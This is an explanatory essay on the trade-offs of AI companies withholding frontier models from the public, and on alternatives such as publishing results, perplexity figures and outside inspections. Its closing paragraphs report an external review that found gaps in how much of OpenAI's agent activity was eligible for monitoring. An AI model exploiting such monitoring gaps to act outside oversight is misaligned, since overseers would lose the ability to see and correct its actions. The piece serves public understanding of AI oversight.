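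Altman and Sutskever see a main benefit of gradual release in letting people find out what AI can do before it becomes much more powerful. Internal use gives that knowledge to a few thousand employees at most. If capability on Epoch's index keeps rising by about 16 points a year, a company that holds a model back for six months leaves the public about eight points behind, roughly half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Schools, banks and legislators would be preparing for the weaker model, with no way to tell how large the gap had become.

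The delay could also backfire. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by about four months on average. If their developers keep up that pace without a stronger public model to imitate, and a company holds its model back for longer than four months, the public may first encounter a new ability in an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Holding back would be safer if open-weight developers, who can learn a good deal from other companies' public models, progressed more slowly.

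Holding models back also weakens deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of forecasting how models will behave, because people ask a much weaker public model for little of the work that the internal one can do. OpenAI can replay its own employees' tasks, but those employees mostly write software and do research, so their requests would be poor preparation for releasing the model to teenagers or patients.

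Companies can give the public some of this information without giving it access to the model, by publishing results. According to Exame, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that he had produced with the help of a research version of Claude. Groups that check proofs by computer said they had verified it. Such a result is a striking warning about what a model can do, but outsiders can't learn from it whether the model follows instructions.

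Developers can also publish measurements. In their November post, Altman and Brockman disclosed OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, although competitors could use the information. They consider it the closest thing to an IQ for models. But it gives poor warning of dangerous abilities, because it improves smoothly even when a particular ability appears abruptly. A government that tracked only perplexity would know that models were getting stronger but not that one had learned to break into hospital computer systems.

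Outside inspectors can look for what neither results nor measurements reveal. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own agents. The researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Customers could not have discovered this gap, however long the models had been on sale.

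OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary. The two evaluator groups could not independently disclose anything it removed. OpenAI said it had since corrected the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not checked the corrections. The evaluators expect future reviews to be more open.
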